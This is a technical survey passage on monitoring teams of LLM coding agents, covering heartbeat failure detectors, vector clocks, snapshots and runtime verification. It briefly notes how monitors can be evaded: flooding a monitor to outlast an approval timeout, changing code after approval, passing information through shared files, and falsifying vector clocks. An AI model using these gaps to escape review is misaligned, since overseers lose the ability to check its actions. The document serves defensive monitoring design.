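A ◇W detector is enough for agreement but of little use for supervision, because it could suspect six of seven working agents forever and still meet its definition. An operator who wants to know whether the second coder in particular has crashed needs at least an eventually perfect detector (◇P), which eventually stops making mistakes about any agent.

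### Lengthening the timeout after each mistake

Chandra and Toueg give a simple algorithm for such a detector. Every agent regularly sends a heartbeat, a short message that signals only that the agent is alive. The monitor keeps a separate timeout for each agent and suspects any agent whose heartbeat doesn't arrive in time. If a heartbeat later arrives from a suspected agent, the monitor withdraws the suspicion and lengthens that agent's timeout.

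Under partial synchrony, this algorithm is eventually perfect. A crashed agent sends nothing more, so its timeout stops growing and runs out, and the monitor then suspects it permanently. Each time the monitor wrongly suspects a working agent, it lengthens that agent's timeout. If the mistakes continued, the timeout would eventually exceed the true bound on delays, and once that bound held, the monitor would make no more mistakes. It can therefore wrongly suspect a working agent only finitely many times.

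This argument holds only if delays have a bound that the timeout can eventually exceed. In a fully asynchronous system, each new delay can be slightly longer than the latest timeout, so the mistakes may never end. No algorithm can avoid this problem, because an eventually perfect detector would make consensus possible in an asynchronous system with one crash, which the 1985 theorem rules out.

Even with a bound, the algorithm can be slow to notice a crash. Suppose the team takes 10,000 steps a day and 99% of them finish within five minutes. A monitor that suspects an agent whenever a step takes longer than five minutes will raise about 100 false suspicions a day. If one agent a day really crashes, about 99% of the monitor's suspicions are wrong. If the monitor instead doubles the timeout after each false suspicion, three doublings raise it from 5 minutes to 40, and a real crash then goes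 unnoticed for 40 minutes.

How much that wait helps depends on how common very long steps are. If step times have an exponential tail, only 0.01% of steps last longer than ten minutes, so doubling the timeout to ten minutes cuts false suspicions to one a day. But if each doubling only halves the share of steps that outlast the timeout, a 40-minute timeout still leaves about 12 false suspicions a day. Freiling and colleagues report that round-trip times on the Internet consistently have a long tail. Step times for LLM agents probably do too, since most tool calls take seconds and a full test suite can take an hour. The dissertation *A new approach to detecting failures in distributed systems* points out that when delays vary this much, there may be no timeout that balances accuracy and speed well.

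### Levels of suspicion, and a test on real networks

The algorithm above never shortens a timeout, so a single outage at the model provider would permanently lengthen every agent's timeout. Many practical detectors instead use recent arrival times to estimate when the next heartbeat is due, then add a safety margin. One of them, 2W, uses a short history to react to sudden changes and a long one to keep track of normal timing.

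Accrual detectors output a number that rises as an agent's silence continues, and each user of the detector chooses the threshold at which to suspect the agent. In the best-known design, the number is φ = −log₁₀(P), where P is the estimated probability that a working process's next heartbeat would arrive later than now. A φ of 2 means that only 1 in 100 gaps between heartbeats lasts this long, and a φ of 3 means 1 in 1,000. Over the 10,000 daily steps, a threshold of 2 gives 100 false suspicions a day, 3 gives ten and 4 gives one. A harness could stop assigning new tasks to the second coder at φ = 1, reassign its current task at 3 and alert a person at 4.

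The accuracy of these figures depends on the estimate of P. The original φ detector models the gaps between heartbeats with a normal distribution, which gives very long gaps a probability near zero. Later accrual detectors use a histogram of past gaps, an exponential distribution or a Weibull distribution, which the designer can fit to less stable networks.

In November 2026, *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini, 2026) compared 13 eventually perfect or similar detectors on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of test machines. One machine monitored three others in Sweden, Poland and Belgium, which sent 10 or 100 heartbeats a second for 24 hours in each setting. The study replayed the recorded arrivals to ten of the detectors so that they all had the same input. The other three ran live because they send their own probes or exchange information. To simulate crashes,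 the study suppressed a machine's messages for 30 seconds at a time.

They then asked which detector made the fewest mistakes within a given detection time. At 100 heartbeats a second and moderate load, allowing two seconds to detect a crash instead of 200 milliseconds cut the lowest rate of false suspicions any detector achieved about a hundredfold. More frequent heartbeats helped only when detection had to be very fast. With 100 milliseconds allowed and no simulated crashes, going from 10 to 100 heartbeats a second removed 99% of the false suspicions. With 500 milliseconds allowed, 10 heartbeats a second did slightly better than 100.

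No detector was best in every case. With 500 milliseconds allowed, 2W was best in 12 of 16 combinations of setting and accuracy measure, but under tighter limits the best detector varied.

One recording contained a gap of 219.7 seconds, although 99.9% of its gaps were shorter than 68 milliseconds. That gap caused only one false suspicion, so it barely changed the rate of mistakes, but it accounted for most of the time that the detectors were wrong. Wang and colleagues note that the rate of mistakes matters more where every mistake triggers something disruptive, and the share of time spent wrong matters more where a program checks the detector at random moments. A monitor that restarts agents should therefore have a low rate of mistakes. If a planner reads the monitor's list of suspects before assigning work, it is more important that errors are short.

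The benchmark involved no LLM agents, and its delays came mostly from networks and busy processors, so its timeouts are no guide to how long to wait for a coding agent. The advice to fix a maximum detection time first and then compare detectors on recorded delays still applies, because a harness already logs when each step starts and ends. An operator could instead ask a language model to judge whether an agent has crashed. Wang and colleagues found that existing proposals for learned detectors don't show that the detectors belong to any of Chandra and Toueg's classes, and an LLM's judgement has no such guarantee either.

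### What a heartbeat proves

In Chandra and Toueg's model, the process that sends the heartbeats is also the one that does the work. In an LLM agent, the harness can send a heartbeat every ten seconds from a separate thread while the model repeats the same failing command or the main loop waits for a tool that will never finish. From such a heartbeat, a monitor can conclude only that part of the harness was running when it sent the message, not that the work was progressing.

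*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with a common format for agents to report their state. Version 0.1, dated October 2026, is a proposal without experiments. Agents push short messages to a status server, which passes each change on to dashboards, orchestrators and other observers. The messages carry no prompts or outputs. They separately describe the agent's lifecycle, health, tasks and turn to speak in a conversation, and any restrictions that an operator or guardrail has placed on it, so they can show that an agent is online, in poor health and waiting for approval at the same time.

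Each agent declares a heartbeat interval of between 1 and 300 seconds. The server marks an agent "unreachable" if it receives nothing for 2.5 intervals, a timeout that allows for one lost heartbeat and some delay. It withdraws the mark as soon as the agent sends anything, so "unreachable" is a suspicion in Chandra and Toueg's sense. But the server doesn't lengthen the timeout after a mistake, so it will keep wrongly suspecting an agent whose reports are regularly late.

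To detect an agent that is alive but stuck, the protocol recommends that heartbeats come from the main work loop and include a counter of completed steps. If a task is in progress and the counter hasn't risen within the time limit the agent declared in advance, the server marks the agent "stalled". Tasks waiting for human approval or another agent don't count as in progress, which avoids false alarms in two of the most common cases where an agent has a good reason to be silent.

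Both recommendations have weaknesses. A simple loop can't send heartbeats while it waits for a tool, so even with the longest interval, the server would mark a coder unreachable 750 seconds (12.5 minutes) into an hour-long test run. To avoid this, the harness would have to keep its main loop free while the tool runs. The counter rises with every model call, tool call or message, so a coder that runs the same failing test 200 times appears to have made 200 steps of progress. The protocol's optional time limit for a whole task would eventually catch this coder, but to catch it sooner, a monitor would have to check whether the steps achieve anything.

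Other components can report on an agent too. If the planner's calls to the second coder keep timing out, the server records this next to the coder's own report that it is healthy, so observers can see the conflict. A supervisor that runs the coder's process can report that it has crashed, and this overrides the coder's last report until the coder sends something new. The supervisor may not have to infer the crash from a timeout, because it can check through the operating system whether the process still exists.

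### Acting on a suspicion

How long a monitor should wait depends on what it will do when the timeout expires. Freiling and colleagues illustrate this with a database commit protocol. Early on, a false suspicion can abort the whole transaction, so it makes sense to wait longer. Near the end, when the outcome is fixed, a false suspicion only replaces one coordinator with another, and a short timeout may save time.

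Pausing new assignments to the second coder is easy to undo, because the planner can start sending it work again if it answers in minute forty-one. Reassigning its current task to the third coder can do more harm, because both agents may finish the task and submit different changes. The harness can prevent a conflict by numbering each assignment and having the committer reject any change that doesn't carry the latest number for its task. A false suspicion then wastes some computation but can't put two versions into the codebase. Chandra and Toueg likewise design their protocols so that false suspicions cause delay but never a wrong result.

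Some steps, such as deleting the coder's working files or telling a customer that the job has failed, can't be undone if the coder reappears a minute later. A monitor that raises 100 false suspicions a day must not take such steps on a timeout alone.

### Making the suspicion true

A monitor can remove the doubt by stopping the agent it suspects. Once the harness has ended the second coder's process, that coder has stopped, even if it was still running when the monitor suspected it. *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (Sabel and Marzullo, 1994) studies this idea in theory. In the fail-stop model, processes fail only by stopping, and the others can reliably detect that they have. An asynchronous system cannot provide this, but Sabel and Marzullo showed that it can provide a substitute that no process inside the system can distinguish from fail-stop.

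Isis, an early toolkit for building distributed programs, removed a suspected process from all its groups, which in effect forced the process to crash. Each false suspicion killed a working process, and too many could shut down the whole system. Chandra and Toueg report that Isis used a timeout of more than ten seconds for this reason. They recommend setting timeouts near the average delay if a mistake only slows a protocol down, and near the worst-case delay if a mistake kills a process.

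Falcon reduces the need to guess whether a process has crashed. Leners, Wu and colleagues observe in *Detecting failures in distributed systems with the FALCON spy network* that systems now often recover so fast that detecting a crash takes longer than repairing it. Falcon places small monitoring modules, called spies, at several layers of a system, such as the application and the operating system. Spies use local information that a remote monitor lacks, such as the operating system's table of running processes, and usually detect a crash in under a second. When the spies can't determine whether a component is working, Falcon kills the smallest part of the system needed to remove the doubt, and only then reports it as down. It therefore never reports a running process as crashed. But if a network failure cuts Falcon off from the component, it can't confirm the kill and has to wait.

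A harness can do the same for LLM agents because it can check whether the second coder's process exists, whether a model call is open and when the last token arrived. The monitor can then detect a dead process without a timeout, and it has to guess only when the process is alive and waiting. Killing a coder that was only slow still destroys any context the harness hasn't saved, which could be 35 minutes of work on a hard bug.

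### When a tool call has already taken effect

Sabel and Marzullo's guarantee covers only what processes inside the system can observe, not what a mail server, a bank or a customer outside it can observe. If the committer sends a merge request and the harness kills it a second later, the request may still take effect after the committer has stopped.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) measures what can happen when an agent treats a missing response as a failed action. In a simulated office, agents had either to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, or to record an invoice. The simulator sometimes returned a timeout for an action it had carried out, showed out-of-date records, or completed only part of an action. In the most difficult setting, 35% of calls were subject to such timeouts.

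One group of agents had instructions to repeat a failed call immediately. The other group's calls went through a wrapper, a layer of ordinary software that checked whether the intended result already existed and repeated the call only if it didn't. The wrapper also labelled each call with an idempotency key, which lets the receiving service recognise and ignore a repeated request. There were 300 runs, 25 for each combination of task, difficulty and method.

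| Most difficult setting | Runs with duplicate effects, immediate retry | Runs with duplicate effects, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | 76% | 20% |

The comparison favours the wrapper somewhat, because the experimenters told the other agents not to check first. It measures the harm done by blind retries, not how often agents would retry blindly without that instruction. The reported success rates can also hide duplicate effects. With the wrapper, all the customer runs in this setting counted as successful, even though 20% of them had duplicate effects and the task allowed only one welcome message. The formal test of success checks the customer's status and activation time but not the number of messages.

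In a separate, smaller test on the customer task, Mansoor and colleagues found that checking without retrying produced duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for checking and then retrying and 42% for retrying immediately. A check can be wrong for the same reason as a timeout, because a record that isn't visible yet may appear a moment later. The wrapper allows for this by reporting "done", "not done" or "unknown", but out-of-date records can still produce a false "not done".

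The same problem arises when a monitor kills an agent and gives its task to another, but the wrapper's keys would help less in that case. The wrapper computes each key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time interval. A replacement committer has a different identity, so its merge request would carry a different key, and the service would treat it as new. To prevent this, the harness would have to derive the key from the task. It should also revoke the old committer's credentials at the service, so that the service rejects a late request, and only then check whether the merge has happened.

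### Waiting for a verdict or checking afterwards

Stopping an agent can't undo what it has already done, so an operator may want a monitor to approve certain actions before they happen. Suppose the monitor takes 30 seconds to decide. If all 10,000 daily steps had to wait for approval, the team's seven agents would together spend about 83 of their 168 hours a day waiting. If only the 100 irreversible steps had to wait, they would spend 50 minutes.

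Waiting also makes the team depend on the monitor. If the monitor crashes, every action that needs its approval stops, and the committer can't tell whether the monitor has crashed or is slow, just as the monitor can't tell with the second coder. The harness therefore needs a rule for when no verdict comes. Blocking the action preserves safety, because nothing happens without approval, but gives up liveness, because the team may wait forever. Letting the action through after ten minutes keeps the team working but gives up the safety guarantee. An agent could then avoid review by keeping the monitor busy for ten minutes, for example by sending it many messages.

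Checking afterwards avoids these delays but lets errors spread. At 10,000 steps a day, the team takes about seven steps a minute, so a monitor that runs ten minutes behind will discover a bad step after about 70 more, some of which may build on the mistake. If the second coder has changed a shared function on its own branch (a separate copy of the code), the team can discard the branch and repeat the later work. Late detection helps little if the committer has published a customer's password.

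It therefore makes sense to require approval only for actions that the team can't undo, and to arrange the work so that there are few of them. The coders can edit and test freely on their own branches, and the monitor can check their work afterwards. Only the merge or the release has to wait for approval. The approval should specify the exact version of the change, because otherwise a coder could alter the code between the approval and the merge.

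The team also needs to notice when the monitor has stopped. Under the Agent Status Protocol, a task that is waiting for approval never counts as stalled, so if the monitor crashes, the committer's task could wait indefinitely without raising an alarm. Gosmar and colleagues therefore have monitoring agents send heartbeats like any other agent. If a monitor becomes unreachable, they suggest restricting the permissions of the agents it was watching until it returns. In the software team, the coders could then keep working on their branches, but the committer could not merge. Wrongly suspecting the monitor would delay some merges but would not let any through unchecked.

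## What can a monitor conclude from messages and logs that arrive out of order?

Suppose the monitor receives three log entries in this order: the committer has merged a change, the test runner has found a failure in that change, and the security reviewer has approved it. Any of them may have spent minutes in a queue, so the order of arrival doesn't show whether the committer merged despite a failed test. Accurate timestamps would show which event came first, but not whether the committer could have known of the failure when it merged. To answer that, the monitor has to work out which information could have reached the committer by then.

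### Happened-before

Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), defined an order of events that needs no physical clock. One event happened before another, written a → b, in exactly these cases:

1. a and b occur in the same process, and a comes first.
2. a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
3. There is an event c such that a → c and c → b.

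If a → b, then a could have influenced b. If neither a → b nor b → a, the two events are concurrent, and neither could have influenced the other. Concurrent events can happen at different times. Two coders who never exchange a message, directly or through others, work concurrently even if one finishes on Monday and the other starts on Tuesday.

Lamport also gave a way to number events consistently with this order. Each process keeps a counter, raises it between events and attaches its value to every message. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached value. If a → b, then a has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't imply that a → b, because concurrent events get numbers too. The counters help all processes handle requests in the same order, but a monitor needs more information to determine whether the committer could have known of the failure.

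### Vector clocks

With vector clocks, each process keeps a vector containing one counter for every process. Schwarz and Mattern give the rules in *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations*. All counters start at zero. A process adds one to its own counter at each event and attaches its vector to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it also compares its vector with the attached one and keeps the higher value for each counter.

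In the example below, the second coder changes its code while the test runner is still testing the old version. The entries of each vector stand for the coder, the test runner and the committer, in that order.

| Event | Vector |
|---|---|
| Coder sends version 1 to the test runner | [1, 0, 0] |
| Test runner receives version 1 | [1, 1, 0] |
| Coder changes the code, creating version 2 | [2, 0, 0] |
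| Test runner sends "passed" to the committer | [1, 2, 0] |
| Committer receives "passed" | [1, 2, 1] |
| Coder sends version 2 to the committer | [3, 0, 0] |
| Committer receives version 2 | [3, 2, 2] |

One event happened before another if and only if their vectors differ and no number in the first event's vector is higher than the matching number in the second's. The creation of version 2, at [2, 0, 0], and the "passed" message, at [1, 2, 0], are therefore concurrent. The test runner had information about only the coder's first event when it reported the pass, so the pass can't be about version 2. The monitor can work this out whatever order the seven entries arrive in. It can also tell that an entry is missing if, for example, it has the committer's last event, [3, 2, 2], but only two events from the coder.

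The harness can maintain the vector clocks without involving the model. It should count a message as received when the text enters the model's context, because an agent can't act on a message that is still in its inbox. Schwarz and Mattern interpret each entry as the number of another process's events that a process knows about. For an LLM agent, the entry is only an upper limit on that number, since the harness may have dropped a message when compressing the context, or the model may not have used it.

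Vector clocks also can't recover the real-time order of events that no message connects. Rodríguez, Castañeda and Piña (2026), in *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems*, studied monitors that try to recover this order by recording when operations start and finish. They proved that such a monitor must either miss some cases in which one operation finished before another started or report some that never occurred.

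The kind of ordering error a log can contain depends on where the recording happens. Suppose a harness logs each tool call just before it starts and again just after it returns. If the log shows the first call ending before the second begins, that is the true order, because the real calls lie inside the logged intervals. But if the second call begins after the first returns and before that return is logged, the two will seem to overlap. Logging from inside the tool, after it starts and before it returns, captures every true precedence but may make some overlapping calls look sequential. A monitor can therefore rely on any order shown in the log of a harness that wraps its tools from outside, but that log may not show the order of every pair of sequential calls.

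### Taking a snapshot of a running team

Many conditions that an operator cares about involve several agents. For example, a team is deadlocked if the committer is waiting for the security reviewer, the reviewer for the second coder, and the coder for the committer, with no message on its way to any of them. The monitor can't observe all the agents at the same instant, and combining observations from different moments can describe a state the team was never in.

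*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) illustrates this with a token that two processes pass back and forth. In the software team, the token could be a lock that allows its holder to edit a shared file. Suppose the monitor records that the second coder holds the lock. The second coder then sends the lock to the third, and the monitor records the messages in transit, including the lock. The combined record contains two locks, although only one exists. If the monitor instead records the messages before the lock is sent, and the coders after it is sent but before it arrives, the record contains no lock.

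To avoid such contradictions, the record has to be a consistent cut. This is a set of events such that, if it contains an event, it also contains everything that happened before it. A record that includes the receipt of a message, for example, must also include its sending. Chandy and Lamport's algorithm produces such a record without pausing the system. It uses a special message called a marker, which the harnesses can handle without showing it to the models:

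1. One agent's harness records the agent's state, then sends a marker to every agent it can write to, before sending them anything else.
2. When a harness receives its first marker, it records its own agent's state and treats the channel on which the marker came as empty. It then sends markers of its own, again before any further messages.
3. For each other incoming channel, the harness records the messages that arrive after it recorded its agent's state and before the marker on that channel. These are the messages in transit.
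4. Once it has received a marker on every incoming channel, the harness sends its record to the monitor.

A snapshot of a team of seven agents who can all write to each other takes 42 markers. The algorithm assumes that each channel delivers every message in the order sent, which a harness can arrange by numbering messages and resending lost ones. It also needs every agent's harness to take part. If the second coder's harness has crashed, the snapshot never finishes, and the monitor again has to guess why an agent is silent.

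A snapshot may record a state that the system was never in. Suppose the planner's harness records the planner's state and sends the coder a marker, and the planner then sends the coder an instruction. Before either arrives, the coder sends the planner a question. When the marker arrives, the coder's harness records that the coder has sent the question. The snapshot therefore shows the question in transit and the instruction not yet sent, although the instruction was sent first. Because the two messages were concurrent, the opposite order would have looked the same to both agents. Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could have gone from its state at the start of the snapshot to the recorded state, and from there to its state at the end.

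This guarantee is enough to detect stable conditions, which stay true once they become true. If the snapshot shows a deadlock, the team is still deadlocked when the snapshot ends. If it shows none, there was no deadlock when the snapshot began, though one may have formed since. The same reasoning applies to termination, which means that no agent has work left and no message is in transit. In a team of LLM agents, these conditions are stable only until something intervenes, since a timeout, a restart or a message from a person can break a deadlock.

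A snapshot reveals much less about temporary conditions. Two coders may edit the same file for three seconds between snapshots without any snapshot showing it. A snapshot may also show both editing at once when one had finished before the other began.

### What possibly happened and what definitely happened

If the monitor has the full log with vector clocks, it can consider every order of events that is compatible with the happened-before relation. A condition possibly held if at least one of these orders passes through a state where it is true, and definitely held if all of them do.

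Suppose the second and third coders each edited the same file once, with no messages between them. The two starts and two finishes could have occurred in six orders, and the edits overlap in four of them. The monitor can conclude that the edits possibly overlapped, but not that they definitely did. If the second coder sent a message after finishing and the third received it before starting, the edits can't have overlapped. If each coder, while still editing, received a message that the other had sent after starting, both must have started before either finished, so the edits definitely overlapped.

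A possible overlap matters even if it didn't occur this time, because nothing in the team's coordination prevented it. *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (Tekken Valapil, Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues, 2017) calls such faults latent bugs and shows how roughly synchronised clocks narrow down the possible orders of events. For example, suppose one process uses a shared resource until time 50 and another starts using it at time 55, each by its own clock. The two uses can't have overlapped if the clocks always differ by less than 5 units, but they may have if the clocks can differ by more and no message rules it out. A harness that runs all seven agents on one machine can use a single clock for its log, which settles many such cases.

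The number of states to check grows quickly. If seven agents each have 100 events and exchange no messages, there are 101⁷ combined states, or about 10¹⁴. For some conditions, the monitor doesn't have to check every state. Tekken Valapil and colleagues note that a monitor can efficiently detect conjunctive conditions, where each part concerns a single agent and all parts must be true together, such as "the reviewer is idle and the test runner is idle".

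For arbitrary Boolean conditions, deciding whether the condition possibly held is NP-complete, a result credited to Garg. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide every case in time polynomial in the size of the log. To see why, suppose each agent has one variable that starts false and later becomes true, and the agents never communicate. Every combination of true and false is then a possible state, so a formula over these variables possibly held if and only if some assignment of values makes it true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is Boolean satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem.

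A monitor for a team of seven rarely faces the worst case, because most useful rules involve two or three agents. Tekken Valapil and colleagues hand the harder cases to a solver, a program that searches for an order of events that satisfies the condition. Its speed depends on the structure of the log. An operator can make checking easier by writing rules as conjunctions where possible.

### A merge with a failed test still in transit

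*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) applies the same ideas to decisions that agents make as they work, rather than to a log examined afterward. The logic extends ZipperGen, a framework in which a programmer writes one description of a team's workflow and the software derives each agent's part. A guard is a condition that an agent's local monitor evaluates before the workflow takes a branch. It can refer to another agent's latest causally visible state, meaning the latest state that happened before the decision.

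His main example is close to the software team. The committer may merge a version only if its guard finds all of the following:

- The latest visible states of the test runner and the security reviewer both concern the version that the committer has been asked to merge.
- In the test runner's history up to that state, there is a "passed" with no later "failed" or "pending".
- In the security reviewer's history up to that state, there is a "cleared" with no later "critical" or "pending".

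A reviewer's status becomes "pending" whenever it starts on a new version, so a pass for an old version can't count for the new one.

Suppose the test runner passes a version at its fourth event and reports this to the committer at its fifth. The test runner keeps testing, finds a failure at its sixth event, and sends an update. The request to merge reaches the committer before that update does. The committer's vector clock entry for the test runner is 5, and as of the test runner's fifth event the pass still stands. If the security review is also clear, the guard allows the merge. In a log sorted by sending time, the failure comes before the merge, so a monitor that checked the rule against that log would block the merge.

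The local monitor can evaluate the guard without the other agents' histories. It stores a vector clock, the value of any variable that a guard reads from another agent, and whether each part of each guard was true at each agent's latest visible event. In the example, the guard has 16 parts and the workflow has four agents, so the monitor stores 64 true-or-false entries. The only variable it stores is the version under review. At each event the monitor updates the condition "passed, with no failure since", which is true if the status is now "passed", or if the condition was true at the previous event and the status is now neither "failed" nor "pending".

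Every message carries the sender's clock and tables. The receiver replaces its own entries for each agent about which the sender has more recent information. If two messages from the same sender arrive in the wrong order, the older one has no clock entries higher than the receiver's, so it can't overwrite newer information.

Bollig proved that the value this procedure computes for a guard always matches the guard's formal meaning, given the events that happened before the decision. The proof checker Lean verified the theorem, the definitions and the update procedure. The verified model doesn't cover the finite tables or the executable evaluation of the Python prototype, so a programming error could still make the prototype behave differently from the model.

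The cost is small:

| Workload | Time to process a received message | Added data per message |
|---|---|---|
| Code review, 4 agents | 0.072 ms | 1.2 KB |
| 32 agents, 16 conditions, 4 variables | 0.557 ms | 17.0 KB |
| 8 agents, 128 conditions, 128 variables | 2.903 ms | 58.0 KB |

These times exclude encoding and transmission, but even the time in the last row is negligible compared with an agent's turn, which takes seconds or minutes. The harness should keep the added data out of the model's context, because 58 KB per message would soon fill it.

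Writing a correct guard may be harder than running one. Bollig asked a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra to generate two small workflows, three times each. All six final versions worked, but in one run the agent first applied the "since" condition to the wrong agent's history and corrected the mistake only after its own tests failed. The tasks didn't include checking that a result belonged to the right version, a check the merge guard relies on.

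### Judging a decision by what the agent could have known

The committer's guard worked correctly, but the committer still merged a version that had already failed a test. An auditor who later sorts the full log by time will see the failure before the merge and may conclude that the committer ignored it. The auditor has to compare vectors to tell whether the committer could have known about the failure. The committer's entry for the test runner was 5 and the failure was event 6, so the committer couldn't have known. If the entry had been 6 or higher, the auditor would have reason to ask why the merge went ahead.

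Replacing the local guard with a central monitor doesn't remove the problem, since the report of the failure may not have reached the central monitor yet either. Making the committer wait five minutes doesn't remove it, because the update may take six. The committer could ask the test runner for its current status before merging, but the test runner might find a failure just after replying. A final verdict would help, where the test runner reports a pass and stops testing that version. The committer then has to wait for the verdict, and the team misses any failures that further testing would have found before the merge. As with approvals, the wait makes most sense where a merge is hard to reverse.

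### Several monitors that may crash

An operator may attach a separate monitor to each agent so that no single crash stops all monitoring, but each monitor then sees only part of what happens. Diekert and Muscholl (2012), in *On distributed monitoring of asynchronous systems*, studied which rules such monitors can enforce locally. Monitors can enforce a ban on two consecutive joint actions, because each participant can remember the last one. They can't locally enforce a ban on one agent doing *a* while another concurrently does *b*, because each agent's own past may be acceptable even when the combination breaks the rule. Neither monitor can detect the violation until later communication brings the two pasts together. The rule "no two coders edit the same file at once" has this problem unless the coders have to obtain a lock.

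Monitoring is harder when monitors can crash, because no monitor can safely wait for another. Castañeda and Rodríguez (2025), in *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems*, proved that such monitors can decide only properties that place no constraint on real-time order. Suppose the rule is that any agent that starts reading the codebase after a merge has finished must get the merged version. One monitor observes the merge and another observes a coder reading the old version. If the merge finished before the read began, the read broke the rule, but if the two overlapped, it may have been allowed. Delays in the monitors' own steps can leave them with the same information in both cases.

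More expressive verdicts don't help with these properties. Even if the monitors could answer "maybe" or report degrees of confidence, they would give the same answers in both cases. Castañeda and Rodríguez describe a way around this for some properties, which requires the monitored system to timestamp its responses. A monitor may then report a fault in a correct run, but only if it has proof that the system can produce an incorrect run. That would be acceptable for finding bugs in a harness, but not for deciding whether to punish a particular agent.

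For properties without real-time order, the number of possible verdicts does matter. Castañeda and Rodríguez recount earlier work by Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers on monitors that each take one sample of a system that has stopped changing, exchange what they found, and give a verdict. With only two possible verdicts, some properties can't be verified. Each property has an alternation number k, roughly the number of times the correct answer can flip as samples from more monitors come in, and k + 1 possible verdicts are always enough. For the property "exactly one agent holds the lock", the answer may change from no to yes when a sample shows a holder, and back to no when another sample shows a second one, so k is 2 and three verdicts are enough. In later work with Bonakdarpour and Rosenblueth, the three extended this to systems that change, and showed that at most 2k + 4 verdicts are needed.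 But their system waits for the monitors to finish with each state before it moves to the next, which a team of LLM agents wouldn't normally do.

### When to answer "unknown"

A monitor also needs a third verdict if messages to it can get lost. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) considers rules that are broken only by a combination of events at different agents. For example, a violation occurs if the reviewer rejects version 7 and the committer merges it. If the monitor has received a report of the merge and nothing from the reviewer, either the reviewer's rejection got lost or the reviewer never sent one. The monitor has the same information in both cases, so if it has to answer "violation" or "no violation" by a deadline, it will be wrong in one of them.

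Kekatos and colleagues conclude that no monitor can always be right, always give a definite answer and always meet its deadline. This doesn't follow from the 1985 consensus theorem, which concerns agreement among several processes, because here there is only one monitor. If both the merge and the rejection arrive, the violation is certain, provided that agents report honestly. But to report that no violation occurred, the monitor has to establish that it isn't missing any messages or log entries.

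A monitor can use two mechanisms to check whether it has received every event. Each agent numbers its own events, so if events 14 and 16 arrive, the monitor can be certain that 15 is missing. Numbering alone can't reveal the loss of an agent's last event, so each agent also regularly sends the highest number it has used. If these messages stop too, the monitor has to rely on a timeout and may wrongly suspect that a working agent has failed. The monitor then limits each verdict to the period for which it has every event, such as "no violation up to 14:05". If one agent falls silent, the time in the verdict stops advancing.

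The test used a simulated surveillance swarm of four vehicles, with missions planned by an LLM. Some runs had no fault, some had a lost message, and some had a jammed vehicle. Across all the runs, rules that spanned several vehicles were violated nine times. Separate guardrails on each vehicle gave a false all-clear for all nine violations, because no vehicle broke a rule by itself. A central monitor without the two mechanisms gave a false all-clear for three, and the full protocol gave none.

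The summaries took up only 24 of the 364 bytes that each vehicle sent per reporting period, but without them the monitor gave a false all-clear in 25 of 72 checks. When the vehicles kept the summaries but sent only every second event report, the monitor gave no false all-clears, but it returned "unknown" in all 69 checks. Dropping either the summaries or half the event reports is therefore a poor way to save bandwidth.

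Large deployments often collect logs through intermediate servers, which can also fail. Kekatos and colleagues destroyed such a server along with the events it hadn't yet passed on. When the server had assigned the event numbers, its replacement started a new sequence, and the monitor gave false all-clears for the rest of the mission. If the vehicles numbered the events instead, the monitor could detect the loss as soon as the affected vehicle reported again. The false all-clears disappeared when the monitor gave verdicts only for the period its logs fully covered. It could reach a verdict on the missing period only if the vehicles still had copies of the lost events. A harness should therefore number events at the agent and keep copies there until the final monitor confirms receipt.

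The same applies to changes in the team. If a coder's log stops because the planner dismissed the coder, the monitor shouldn't wait for more entries, but if it stops because of a network fault, the monitor should. When the monitor in the experiment treated a long silence as a departure, it gave 24 false all-clears. When it assumed that silent vehicles were still present, it left unresolved 27 checks that it could have decided. Both problems disappeared once arrivals and departures were numbered like other events. This matters for harnesses that let agents start and stop sub-agents during a run.

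### Hidden channels

All these methods assume that the monitor's record includes every path along which information travels. Lamport described how a missing path can lead to the wrong order. A person submits a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who submits a request on a second computer. The system may put the friend's request first because it has no record of the call.

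LLM agents have many such channels. The second coder may write a note in a shared file that the third coder reads, without either sending a message. If the harness attaches vector clocks only to messages, it will treat the two coders' work as concurrent. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that the third coder didn't know about a problem described in the note. The committer's guard could also block a merge because the test result reached the committer through a file instead of a message.

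The harness can close this channel by storing a vector clock with each version of a file and merging it into the clock of any agent that reads the file. *Token Coherence* (2026), which adapts methods for keeping processor caches consistent to files that LLM agents share, describes version numbers as sufficient for a single file. When changes to one file depend on the contents of another, full vector clocks may be necessary, and the paper's system supports them but doesn't use them by default. Software projects have many such dependencies because functions in one file call functions in others, so a monitor of coding agents probably needs the full clocks.

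Files in a shared codebase are easy to track because the harness handles every read and write. It can't attach a logical timestamp to a public web page, an email thread or a conversation between two people who each supervise an agent. Lamport proposed two remedies for such outside communication: have the user pass on the timestamp of the first request, or use physical clocks accurate enough to order the requests correctly. Good physical clocks at least let the monitor rule out influence in one direction, since the third coder can't have acted on a note written later.

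### Agents that falsify the record

Vector clocks also depend on every process updating them honestly. Misra and Kshemkalyani (2025) proved in *Byzantine-tolerant detection of causality* that a single Byzantine process makes it impossible to determine happened-before reliably in an asynchronous system. Suppose the second coder learns that a test failed, then sends the committer a message with an old vector that omits the failure. The record will contain no path from the failure to the committer, even though the coder's message may have depended on that failure. When processes send messages to one recipient at a time, a Byzantine process can also invent a path by reporting a message that nobody sent.

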